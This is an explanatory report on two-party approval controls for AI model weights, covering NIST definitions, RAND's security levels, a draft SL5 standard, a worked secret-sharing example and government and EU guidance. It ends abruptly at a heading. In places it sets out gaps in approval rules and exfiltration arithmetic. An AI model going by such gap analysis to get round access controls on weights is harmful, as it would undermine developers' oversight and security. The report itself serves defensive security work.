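# Two-party control over AI model weights: what security standards require, what developers say they do, and how outsiders could check

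## What two-party control is and why it is applied to model weights

Two-party control over AI model weights is a security rule that prevents any one person from accessing or copying the weights, or changing the code that protects them, without approval from a second authorized person. A system enforces the rule by rejecting requests that lack this approval.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. RAND, a US research organization, defined five security levels for weights that later standards build on. Its 2024 report describes weights as the product of a model's expensive inputs: computing power, data and improvements in method. The report cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so at the time. Someone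 who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights.

A stolen copy also leaves most of the developer's safeguards behind. Filters that screen requests, staff who watch for abuse and the power to close a user's account all depend on the model running on the developer's servers. A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests does travel with the weights, but whoever holds them can train it away. And nobody can recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. (Where a developer publishes its weights on purpose, guarding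 particular copies is pointless.)

Weights also suit this kind of protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a brief conversation. An approval rule can't prevent that kind of leak. Weights are files, terabytes of them for a leading model, and most people who work with a model never need to read the files directly. An approval rule therefore has to cover only a fairly small number of actions, nearly all of which pass through a computer that can block them.

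### The two dangers

Two-party control guards against dishonest employees and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, includes both threats. Among the methods listed are bribery, extortion, planting a candidate in a job, tricking someone into revealing a password, and finding a password left exposed. The experts disagreed about much, especially what the most capable states can do, but they came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

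The two cases look the same to the system that guards the weights, because in both a valid account requests something it is permitted to access. Two-party control makes one account insufficient, without trying to tell honest requests from dishonest ones. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, says that multi-party authorization (the same idea, with two or more approvers) protects against both a lone insider and a single compromised workstation, and that a second reader also catches mistakes. It warns, however, that if every approver works on the same kind of centrally managed machine, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several and supply both approvals.

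Two people can also conspire or give in to threats. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, opens with the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow. Robbers poured liquid accelerant over the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination, and left with three tons of gold. Another employee had told them which two guards to pick. Two-party control helps, but only by raising the number of people an attacker must corrupt, coerce or impersonate from one to two.

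Two-party control was in use by 1855, when the South-Eastern Railway Company shipped gold in safes with two locks and kept the keys in different towns so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves made wax impressions of both keys, one of which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. By 1914, at least one American safe-deposit company described requiring two keys, one held by the renter and one by the company, as its ordinary practice. Modern banks require two people to complete certain transactions. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed the same rule for AI systems, citing vaults and review procedures in manufacturing and finance.

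### The definition in NIST's catalogue

The most useful official definition comes from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-3 requires systems to enforce whatever access rules an organization has adopted. An optional addition, AC-3(2), is called "dual authorization". It reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank that the organization fills with privileged commands or other actions it chooses. NIST explains that dual authorization mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". It advises organizations to consider rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

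Because of the word "enforce," a memo asking staff to get a colleague's agreement would not meet the control. The blank matters more, because NIST wrote the control for every kind of organization and does not mention model weights, so a developer could fill the blank with one rarely used command and truthfully report that it had adopted AC-3(2).

It is also unclear whether the requester counts as one of the two people. NIST's sentence could mean a requester and one approver, or two approvers in addition to the requester. The difference matters in practice because an attacker may have compromised the first approver's account, which is why Google Cloud recommends a second level of approval in its documentation on temporary access.

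### What two-party control is not

Multi-factor authentication requires one person to prove their identity in two ways. NIST's definition, which WebOfTrust reproduces in its glossary, lists three types of factor: something you know, something you have and something you are. An engineer who types a password and then touches a security key has supplied two factors, but this check doesn't stop a dishonest engineer who has both. Barrett and colleagues describe a stronger version in which the same person confirms a risky command on a separate, hardened phone. This defends well against an attacker who controls many office computers, but they write that it does nothing against insiders when used alone.

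Separation of duties divides a process so that nobody holds every role in it. One employee may grant permissions on the weight store but not read it, while another may read it but not grant permissions. This is sensible, but the second employee can still copy the weights alone. The terms are used inconsistently. Pedersen treats "segregation of duties" as the financial industry's name for two-person control, and US bank examiners use the phrase for two people completing one transaction. Only the details of a given rule show whether it requires separation of duties or two-person control.

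Two-person integrity requires two people to be physically present. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text on handling cryptographic keys, prescribes the constant presence of two authorized people and two combination locks on the container. Two technicians who enter a server room together satisfy such a presence rule even if one plugs in a drive while the other is reading a label. Under dual authorization, the approver can be in another country. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for the highest of RAND's security levels, uses dual authorization for operations on protected models and two-person integrity, with two people present at all times, for the rooms that house them.

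NIST uses these terms inconsistently. Its glossary defines *dual authorization* as requiring the "presence and actions" of two people, and *two-person control* as continuous surveillance of material by two people, but AC-3(2) gives "two-person control" as a synonym for approval by two people. Anyone who finds "two-person control" in a company's policy has to check which sense the company means.

Log review detects misuse only after it has happened. If an engineer copies the weights on Friday evening and a colleague finds the entry in the access log on Monday, the review may identify the thief, and the prospect of it may deter some people, but the weights have already been taken. Monday may be soon enough to catch a bad configuration change, because someone can reverse it. Logs can also lack detail. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record of someone opening an unrestricted session on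 a machine does not show what they did there, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that try to record it.

### The six parts of a rule

Every two-party rule has to settle six things, even if some are never written down. Here is an invented example for a developer's store of model weights.

| Part | The invented rule |
|---|---|
| Act covered | Reading or copying the weight files; changing the software that controls access to them |
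| Who may ask | Engineers on the team that runs the model |
| Who may approve | Any other member of that team, never the requester |
| When approval comes | Before access opens |
| How long it lasts | Four hours |
| What enforces it | The storage service will not decrypt the files without a recorded second approval |

Changing any one part of a two-party rule can leave it with little effect. If the rule covers only reading from the main store, and a nightly backup sits elsewhere under ordinary permissions, the backup is a bypass, a route to the weights that avoids the second approval. RAND includes extra, less secure copies in its list of ways to steal weights. The rule should also cover changes to the access software, since an engineer who can edit that software alone can delete the check. Barrett and colleagues prefer approval of one narrow action to approval of membership in a group with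 wide powers, because the approver then knows what they are agreeing to.

The choice of approver is partly a social question, because an engineer may not feel free to refuse a manager or a colleague standing at the desk. Barrett and colleagues advise making sure, before building anything, that people can say no, since otherwise the system is "of little value". The approver can also be software. Google Cloud lets customers appoint service accounts, which are accounts used by software, to approve requests by checking them against a ticket. This is probably fine for routine maintenance, but if the requester can also write the ticket, they can get approval without involving anyone else.

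The strength of two-party control depends partly on how long an approval lasts. Standing access never expires, so a manager can approve an engineer once, when the engineer joins the team, and the engineer can act alone from then on. Time-limited access ends by itself. An enhancement to NIST's account-management control calls for temporary accounts to end automatically after a set period.

Many systems have a "breakglass" mechanism for emergencies that skips authorization altogether, and NIST's AC-3(10) provides for an audited override in defined conditions, such as a threat to human life. While an override is in use, the organization relies on log review, so it matters how often staff use it. Barrett and colleagues warn that overrides can become routine without a culture of careful auditing.

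Pedersen distinguishes enforcing two-party control with engineered safeguards, such as a safe with two locks, from relying on people to follow procedures. Thiergart and colleagues name two engineered methods for weights. In an approval workflow, software checks for the second approval before it acts, but whoever administers that software may be able to bypass the check. Under split knowledge, no single person holds the whole cryptographic key.

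In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people. In the two-person version, a random straight line crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and each person gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Two points fix the line and therefore the secret. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, so its holder learns nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic in a finite number system, which makes this exactly true.) To require *k* people, the scheme uses a random polynomial of degree at most *k* − 1 instead of a line. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects a recovery key by secret sharing and needs at least five shareholders to rebuild it. Once the holders combine their shares, however, the complete key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to take it.

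### Four kinds of statement

Public documents about two-party control contain requirements, promises, claims that it is in place and, much less often, evidence that it is operating. The four can sound nearly identical. The sentences below are invented.

A standard might contain the requirement "Copying model weights shall need the approval of two authorized persons." That binds only those who adopt the standard or fall under a law that cites it, and it does not show whether any developer has adopted it. A developer might promise, "We will require a second employee's approval for access to the weights of our most capable models." This commitment is public, but the company may not have built anything yet, and it still decides which models count.

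The next kind of statement is a company's claim that the mechanism exists, such as "We have implemented two-party authorization for access to model weights." Anthropic listed two-party authorization for weight access among its security controls in May 2025, and Google Cloud has stated that its personnel cannot reach customer data without another person's approval. Such a claim may well be true, but on its own it does not settle the six parts of the rule or show whether a bypass exists.

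Evidence that the control worked in practice would instead be a statement such as "From January to June, outside testers, each acting alone, tried 40 times to reach the weights through the six known routes. Every attempt failed, and a second person had approved each of the 212 access grants in the log." Auditors use the term "operating effectiveness" for whether a control worked throughout a period, as distinct from whether it was well designed. Even this statement would cover only the known routes and those six months.

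The gap between how two-party control is designed and how people operate it goes back at least to the two-key safe-deposit box. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association, reporting on safe-deposit companies, complained that attendants often took out and replaced customers' boxes while "handling both keys", at times with the customer out of sight.

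## What RAND's security levels ask more than one person to approve

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop. It describes those attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
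| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking institutions, in their standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top such institutions, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

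The figures in the SL3 row describe a syndicate. Insiders, such as RAND's example of a senior member of the research team, have far less money and expertise but start with access. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop, but only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5. In 2024 it thought SL5 was out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities.

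RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, and each list includes the measures from all lower levels. To decide where a measure belonged, RAND asked experts how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 attack methods against an average technology company. It started by placing each measure at the lowest level where the attack it counters became feasible. The scores for bribery probably explain why second approvers first appear at SL3. For attackers in the SL1 and SL2 rows, the experts gave bribery the lowest score, which means at most a 20% chance of success. For those in the SL3 row, they gave it four out of five, which means 60% to 80%. Extortion has the same scores.

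### One person is enough at SL1 and SL2

SL1 calls for an access control system and a log of which account opened the weights and when. SL2 adds more controls but doesn't require a second person's approval. At SL2, an engineer on the team that develops a model connects from the company's internal network, or through a private link to it, and touches a hardware security key. The engineer must touch the key again before any action that comes more than a minute or so after the last touch. The weights are encrypted, and the decryption keys sit in a key management system that requires authentication. A log that nobody can edit records every step. These controls make it hard for a stranger to pose as the engineer, but they don't stop the engineer from acting alone.

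RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it acknowledges that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL2 also allows untracked copies of the weights on internal servers if the company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. An approval rule would be hard to enforce over such copies because no single system controls access to all of them. SL3 therefore restricts the weights to a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers can no longer make their own extra copies.

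### Changing the code that guards the weights

The SL3 list includes an item called "multiparty authorization", which covers changes to software: "Updates to sensitive code need to be approved by at least two people." This protects the weights only indirectly, by protecting the software that controls access to them. The item could also be read as covering access to the weights themselves, because it appears in a list of protections for all "sensitive interactions", which include such access, but RAND specifies two people only for code updates.

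RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for example through a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files outside the standard tools, or an existing vulnerability. Code-management tools commonly let administrators override a required review, so a developer can turn the rule on and its administrators may still be able to bypass it.

RAND does not make clear whether the author of a change counts as one of the two people, and NIST's definition of dual authorization has the same ambiguity. It is also unclear whether "sensitive code" includes configuration, such as the list of people who may approve changes. But at SL2 RAND treats configuration files that affect security as sensitive, so a careful developer would include them.

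Approvers review only the proposed change, and the code they approve may rely on outside software that neither of them has read. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that machine-learning infrastructure has many such dependencies and is less secure than other software. Nevo gave the example of the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. The attackers got into one supplier's update mechanism, about 18,000 organizations downloaded the tampered updates, and the attackers then installed malware in more than 200 of them. An approval rule inside those organizations would have caught this only if the approvers had inspected the supplier's update. At SL3, RAND asks that any code with access to the weights use as little outside code as possible, and only code that is well established.

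SL4 adds a delay between the proposal and approval of a change to the weight interface's code, for example at least 24 hours, so that several people can see the change and block it. RAND is concerned about an attacker who has taken over more than one employee's device and could propose a malicious change from one machine and approve it from another overnight. With the delay, the change is still pending when people come to work. This only helps if somebody looks. A change proposed on a Friday evening would also clear a 24-hour wait before Monday, unless the delay counted only working hours.

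### Copying the full weights

RAND's most explicit approval rule covers deliberate copies of the full weights, for instance to set up a new data center or duplicate a production model. At SL3, every such copy needs approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a number of copies fixed in advance, all of which must stay within the access control system. The developer must also monitor and record the copying, and no more than 20 people may be able to copy the weights.

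This item specifies more of the six parts of a two-party rule than any other in RAND's lists. It identifies the act, partly specifies who approves it, and requires a new decision each time, so a manager can't give an engineer general permission to copy. RAND doesn't say how many people "multiple" means or what should enforce this particular rule, although a general SL3 principle is that software should enforce security policies wherever feasible.

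### Reading the weights

SL3 forbids most reading of the weights, so there is nothing to approve in those cases. Even authorized staff are not allowed direct read access to a copy, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. They must use a restricted interface, and RAND describes three kinds that it would accept. A developer's security team may reject some of these or add others.

One kind consists of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns text. Researchers who are training a model further also need a function that runs their inputs through the model and returns the result from its last layer, and another that passes corrections back from that layer. Certifying such functions takes care, because some that look harmless can expose the weights. If a function returns the weight at a given position, someone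 could copy every weight by calling it once for each position. An engineer could also extract the weights through a function that lets users choose how to calculate the model's error.

Another kind lets researchers run any code next to the weights but caps how much data can come out. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts that have a quota, for example 50.

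The remaining kind is a sealed network. Engineers can do whatever they want with the weights on a computer with no outside connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

None of these interfaces requires a second person to approve each use. In the sealed room at SL3, an engineer could read every weight alone but could carry out only what fits in memory or on paper. RAND allows up to 100 people to have output-limited access and up to 50 to have direct access on an isolated network. Nobody may have persistent access, and permissions must be renewed periodically. RAND does not say how often or by whom, so a developer that renewed everyone's permissions once a year could claim to comply.

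Another SL3 item comes close to requiring a second person's consent. Sensitive actions, which RAND says include direct access to the weights, cannot take effect immediately and need a review by security staff. RAND doesn't say whether the reviewer must look at each session or can approve a type of work once, or who reviews the security team's own requests.

RAND concedes that many existing workflows fit none of the three interfaces because they give full access to the weights. These include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside). A developer that depends on such tools can rebuild them, move them into a sealed room, or keep direct access and require a colleague's approval for it. The last option would be two-party control in the plainest sense, but it would still fall short of SL3 because two people who agreed to steal the weights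 could take the whole file.

The higher levels rely even less on anyone's consent. At SL4, once the technology is ready, the weights should be decrypted only inside protected hardware that runs audited code and outputs only the model's response. One option at SL5 is a new version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that organizations already use to guard cryptographic keys. It would hold the weights themselves and have no function for outputting them, so no number of signatures could release them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

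### Entering the room and taking data out

At SL3, every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints, but one authorized person can go through them alone. SL4 is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule because guards and digital systems must prevent even two people together from physically reaching the protected machines "without further approval or validation". That validation could presumably come from an electronic system instead of a third person.

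SL5 requires supervised access, so nobody, however senior or trusted, may interact with the system unless other authorized people are present. Besides this presence rule, or two-person integrity, RAND's SL5 list has an approval rule for developers that keep the weights on a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve any removal of information from that network, whether on a USB stick, a hard drive or paper. Removals should be rare and total no more than 50 GB a month. Each storage device used for them should hold at most a hundredth of the full weights.

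SL5 also rules out the emergency exceptions that most approval systems have. If someone loses a key that protects the weights, the data it protects are permanently lost, because RAND allows no recovery system and no way to escalate a request. Staff also may not break a security rule to repair an outage. A breakglass override would therefore be incompatible with SL5, although NIST's catalogue allows for one.

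### How much a second approver adds

RAND's lists combine limits on how many people have access with rules about approval. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo used a simple calculation to show why the limits matter. Suppose that 50 employees can read a company's weights and its chief executive is 98% sure that each of them is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that sure of 50 people.

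Nevo was talking about employees who might steal, but the same arithmetic applies to accounts that an outsider might take over, and it extends to a rule that requires two accounts. If each of *n* accounts has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The chance that at least two are compromised is that figure minus the chance that exactly one is, which is *n* × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹.

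| | 50 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised (enough if one person can act alone) | 64% | 33% |
| At least two compromised (needed if a second must approve) | 26% | 6% |

With 50 accounts, requiring a second approver cuts the risk from 64% to 26%. Reducing the list to 20 people without a second approver cuts it to 33%, and doing both cuts it to 6%. The measures reinforce each other because an attacker who faces a second approver needs a pair of accounts, and reducing the list from 50 people to 20 cuts the number of possible pairs from 1,225 to 190.

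These figures assume that every account has the same 2% risk of compromise over the same period, and that the attacker controls both accounts at once. They also assume that any two accounts are enough, one to ask and one to approve, and that no other defense stops the attacker. RAND's copying rule is stricter, because one of the approvers has to be an executive. The 2% is only an illustration.

The weakest assumption is that attackers capture each account independently, given Barrett and colleagues' warning about approvers who all use the same kind of machine. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a single attack that captures every account. The risk for 20 accounts with a second approver then rises from 6% to about 11%, and adding more approvers could not bring it below 5%.

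The table's figures for dishonest employees could be too high or too low. Two people who would each steal the weights may never find out about each other, in which case 26% is too high. The figure could also be too low, because a thief may only need an approver who believes a false reason, not a dishonest one. RAND points out that someone recruiting an insider can pretend to be anyone and tailor the story to what the target already believes. The same deception might work on an approver.

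### How long a slow theft would take

RAND's quota of 1 GB a month per researcher provides some of the protection that an approval rule might otherwise provide, without anyone having to approve each gigabyte that leaves. If the weights take up 1 TB (1,000 GB) and thieves use their whole quota to steal them, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Fifty researchers, or one attacker controlling 50 accounts, would need 20 months.

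A thief may not need the full terabyte. Models often store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that versions with 4 bits per weight still perform decently. A thief would then have a quarter as much data to move, and 50 accounts could move it in five months. Many models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. On that assumption, 50 accounts would need two months. One account would still need more than eight years, so the quota is a strong defense against a single thief but a much weaker one against a group.

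Such a theft probably wouldn't go unnoticed for months, since SL3 also calls for automated detection of unusual traffic. But RAND's two suggested limits allow very different amounts of output. Fifty quotas of 1 GB a month add up to 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model, while the suggested cap on total output is 1% a year, or 10 GB. Even one researcher's quota, at 12 GB a year, would slightly exceed that cap. A developer that adopted only the quotas would have far weaker protection than one that adopted the cap, but both could say that they followed RAND's example.

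At SL4, a hardware limit caps the total data that can leave the protected area over all continuous connections, for example at 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, stealing the full terabyte over those connections would take 20 years, no matter how many accounts the attacker held. The SL5 allowance for isolated networks, 50 GB a month, equals the combined quotas of 50 researchers, but it is safer because several people have to inspect and approve what leaves.

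### What the experts disagreed about

RAND's interviewees disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 fall between these positions, and the smallest group holds the most dangerous power. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the conflict, because a researcher who cannot extract the weights is less of a risk. That seems right, but experts also disagreed about interfaces that limit output, in what RAND calls a heated debate. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, others ineffective and very disruptive.

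The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, where approval rules begin, some wanted the whole list a little stricter or a little looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which matter most. RAND's lists are therefore decent evidence that experts consider two approvers for sensitive code a sensible precaution at SL3, but weak evidence of how much security the rule adds.

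RAND describes the lists as informational, not as a standard. They are meant to help security teams calibrate their decisions, and RAND accepts that a developer may reach the same goal in a slightly different way. So a company that says it meets SL3 could mean that it follows RAND's list, including the rule on code changes, or that it believes its own measures would stop a crime syndicate or an insider. It could make the second claim without requiring a second approver for anything. RAND's other publications do not strengthen the rule. A separate RAND table of controls for model weights includes encryption, role-based access, a central inventory and isolated storage, but no second approver. The table also recommends regular backups, and an approval rule would have to cover each of these extra copies.

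### Whether the 2026 report changes the rules

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models, does not change the approval rules for weights. It says that its levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, extend the earlier framework rather than replace it. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, so WSL3 in other documents means the SL3 described here.

The new levels have their own multi-person rules. ISL3 calls for developers to split their most sensitive keys among several parties, as in Shamir's secret sharing scheme. At ISL4, no one may access the most sensitive insights alone. ISL5 requires a formal "two-person rule" for moving data between physically separate compartments, with checks on the contents before and after each transfer.

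The ISL4 rule is more direct than anything in the 2024 lists about reading weights, but it covers weights only if a developer chooses to extend it to them. RAND also lets an organization choose different levels for weights and insights. In its example, a developer aims for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, and none of these additional rules would apply to that developer.

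## What later standards, official codes and laws add

RAND offered its lists as advice, so a second approver is mandatory only if a later standard, code or law requires one. None of the official texts discussed here requires one for a developer's model weights. The most precise rule is in the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is a voluntary draft.

### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI developers, data center operators and government specialists. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to let US developers reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed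 does not imply that they endorse everything in the document or promise to follow it.

Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and vetting programs. It is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which means it reprints controls from the catalogue, adds guidance and fills in some of the details they leave blank.

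For AC-3(2), dual authorization, the guidance asks developers to emphasize operations that involve "covered models" or the cryptographic keys that protect them. Covered models are those that pass a capability threshold the developer sets. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone in the highest of five vetting tiers. Enforcement has to be technical, through either split knowledge of a key or an approval workflow.

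The custodian rule stops two lightly vetted employees from approving each other's requests. Everyone in the five tiers fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The top two tiers add interviews with the employee and references. Custodians are also screened again every 13 months and accept restrictions on later jobs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since a private company can't search government records as a security agency can, and they give the limits of private vetting as a reason for dual authorization. But the second person need not be a custodian and may have had much weaker checks.

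The draft's two-person presence rule applies to "Red Zones", the hardened areas that hold the protected network. A custodian must also continuously escort anyone there who is not a custodian. This could be very expensive because Red Zones include every place from which staff can use the protected network, even remote offices. On a literal reading, most researchers would need an escort at their own desks. The draft doesn't specify whether one custodian could escort a whole room, or whether an escorted visitor counts as one of the two people.

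### A key that any two of three people can rebuild

A small example shows how split knowledge works. Suppose a developer encrypts a stored copy of a model and wants any two of three employees, A, B and C, to be able to unlock it. The key is a number from 0 to 10, and sums wrap around at 11, as hours do at 12 on a clock.

The key is 7. A computer randomly picks a second number, called the step, which here is 3. A's share is the key plus one step, B's is the key plus two steps, and C's is the key plus three.

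| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps to 2 | 2 |
| C | 7 + 9 = 16, which wraps to 5 | 5 |

If A and B meet, they can find the step by subtracting A's share from B's, which gives −8 and wraps to 3. Subtracting the step from A's share gives the key, 7. A and C can also find the key this way. Their shares differ by −5, which wraps to 6, and since they are two steps apart, each step is 3.

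A learns nothing about the key from one share, because a share of 10 fits a key of 7 with a step of 3 and a key of 4 with a step of 6 equally well, and every other key from 0 to 10 also has a matching step. This example uses Shamir's straight line in a finite number system. For a real 256-bit key, the sums would wrap around at a prime number at least 78 digits long.

A third share protects against loss. If only A and B held shares and either share were destroyed, nobody could open the copy again. But with a third share, any of three pairs could conspire, instead of just one. Under the custodian rule, at least two of the three holders must be custodians. If only A were a custodian, B and C could rebuild the key without one.

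The scheme still exposes the whole key to the computer that splits it and to the one that later rebuilds it. It also protects only an encrypted copy, and a model has to be decrypted somewhere to answer requests. Split knowledge therefore seems best suited to rare acts, such as opening a backup or moving a model to another site. Under the draft, hardware limits how fast data can leave the protected machines, so a full copy would have to travel on an encrypted physical drive, which is an obvious use for split knowledge. An approval workflow suits more frequent acts better, since it can record a reason and make access expire.

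### What the draft leaves to each developer

The draft doesn't fill in the blank in NIST's AC-3(2) for which actions need two people. It sets values for some other controls, but each organization chooses any it leaves open. A developer therefore writes its own list of actions, and also sets the threshold at which a model counts as "covered". The list can't include every use of the weights, because a running model uses them constantly. It could sensibly include copying, exporting, decrypting and changing permissions. A list with only exports would also fit the wording, but it would ignore the emphasis on keys.

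Like NIST, Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether the requester counts as one of the two people, and their guidance on AC-3(2) sets no time limit for an approval. They call for technical enforcement but not for a test to confirm that one person acting alone will fail.

The draft also leaves unclear how far dual authorization protects the code around the weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run on machines with direct access to covered models, and staff may not write code interactively there. But if one employee could use the signing key alone, that employee could approve a program that copies the weights. A careful developer would therefore put the signing key under dual authorization too. The draft's phrase about keys "protecting" covered models probably includes signing keys, but it doesn't mention them by name. RAND's SL3 rule is clearer, requiring two people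 to approve changes to sensitive code.

### US agency guidance

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) has the clearest official wording on two-party control. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends an access control system that gives only selected privileged users access to the model weights, "with two-person control (TPC) and two-person integrity (TPI)".

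That sentence names both the approval rule and the presence rule, but the agencies wrote the guidance for organizations that run AI systems built by somebody else, such as a company that hosts a bought model on its own servers. For design and development, they refer readers to a separate set of guidelines. They also give the sentence as an example of how to fix blind spots in a system's defenses, and tell readers to adapt the document's advice to their own circumstances.

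The agencies don't define either term. Because NIST uses "two-person control" inconsistently, an organization could read both terms as requiring only that two people be present, and never build an approval step. The performance goal cited beside the sentence doesn't clarify the terms. It concerns keeping administrators' accounts separate from ordinary ones, so an organization could meet it and still let one administrator copy the weights.

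NIST treats two-party control as optional in its guidance for developers. SP 800-218A, its 2024 supplement on secure software development for generative AI, lists multi-party authorization, encryption and air-gapped systems among the extra protections that developers can choose for model weights in proportion to risk.

A more specific document may follow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, with model weights among the components to protect. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) One of the five planned overlays is for developers, and it would be the natural place for NIST to fill in the blank in AC-3(2), but in late October it was still a proposal.

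### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. They agreed to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. They also agreed to limit access to those weights to people whose jobs require it and to run a program for detecting insider threats.

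These commitments do not include a second approver. An engineer whose job requires the weights could have standing access and use it alone, and the detection program might detect a theft only afterward. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues, which California's law arguably now does for weights.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has by far the most detail on weights of the official texts here. It gives providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other means instead.

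A company that signs the Code has to define which attackers its security should stop, and insiders must be among them. It then applies a list of measures, each tied to an objective. For weights that it has not published, the company must:

- keep a registry of every device and location that stores a copy
- control access on those devices and raise an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged one
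- encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- authorize only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months
- limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface without extra protections
- run background checks on people who have, or might get, access to the weights or to the systems that control it

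None of these measures requires a second approver. A manager could authorize an engineer in January, and the engineer could read the weights alone until the next check in July. The registry would still help a developer that wanted an approval rule, because it would show where all the copies are.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the Code must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on its security measures, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights. This requirement obliges the company to describe the alignment but not to reach SL3, so it does not make RAND's rules on approving code changes and copies binding.

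Signatories to the Code may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the choice to the AI Office. Two-party control could be such a replacement. Limiting the number of people with access is meant to reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts, and a developer that needed to give 50 people access could argue that requiring a second approver also reduces that risk. The earlier calculation gives this argument some support, since adding a second approver for 50 accounts reduced the risk slightly more than cutting the number of accounts to 20 did.

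The Code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. A model can therefore lose its protection under the Code as open models improve, even if its developer still keeps the weights secret.

### California and New York

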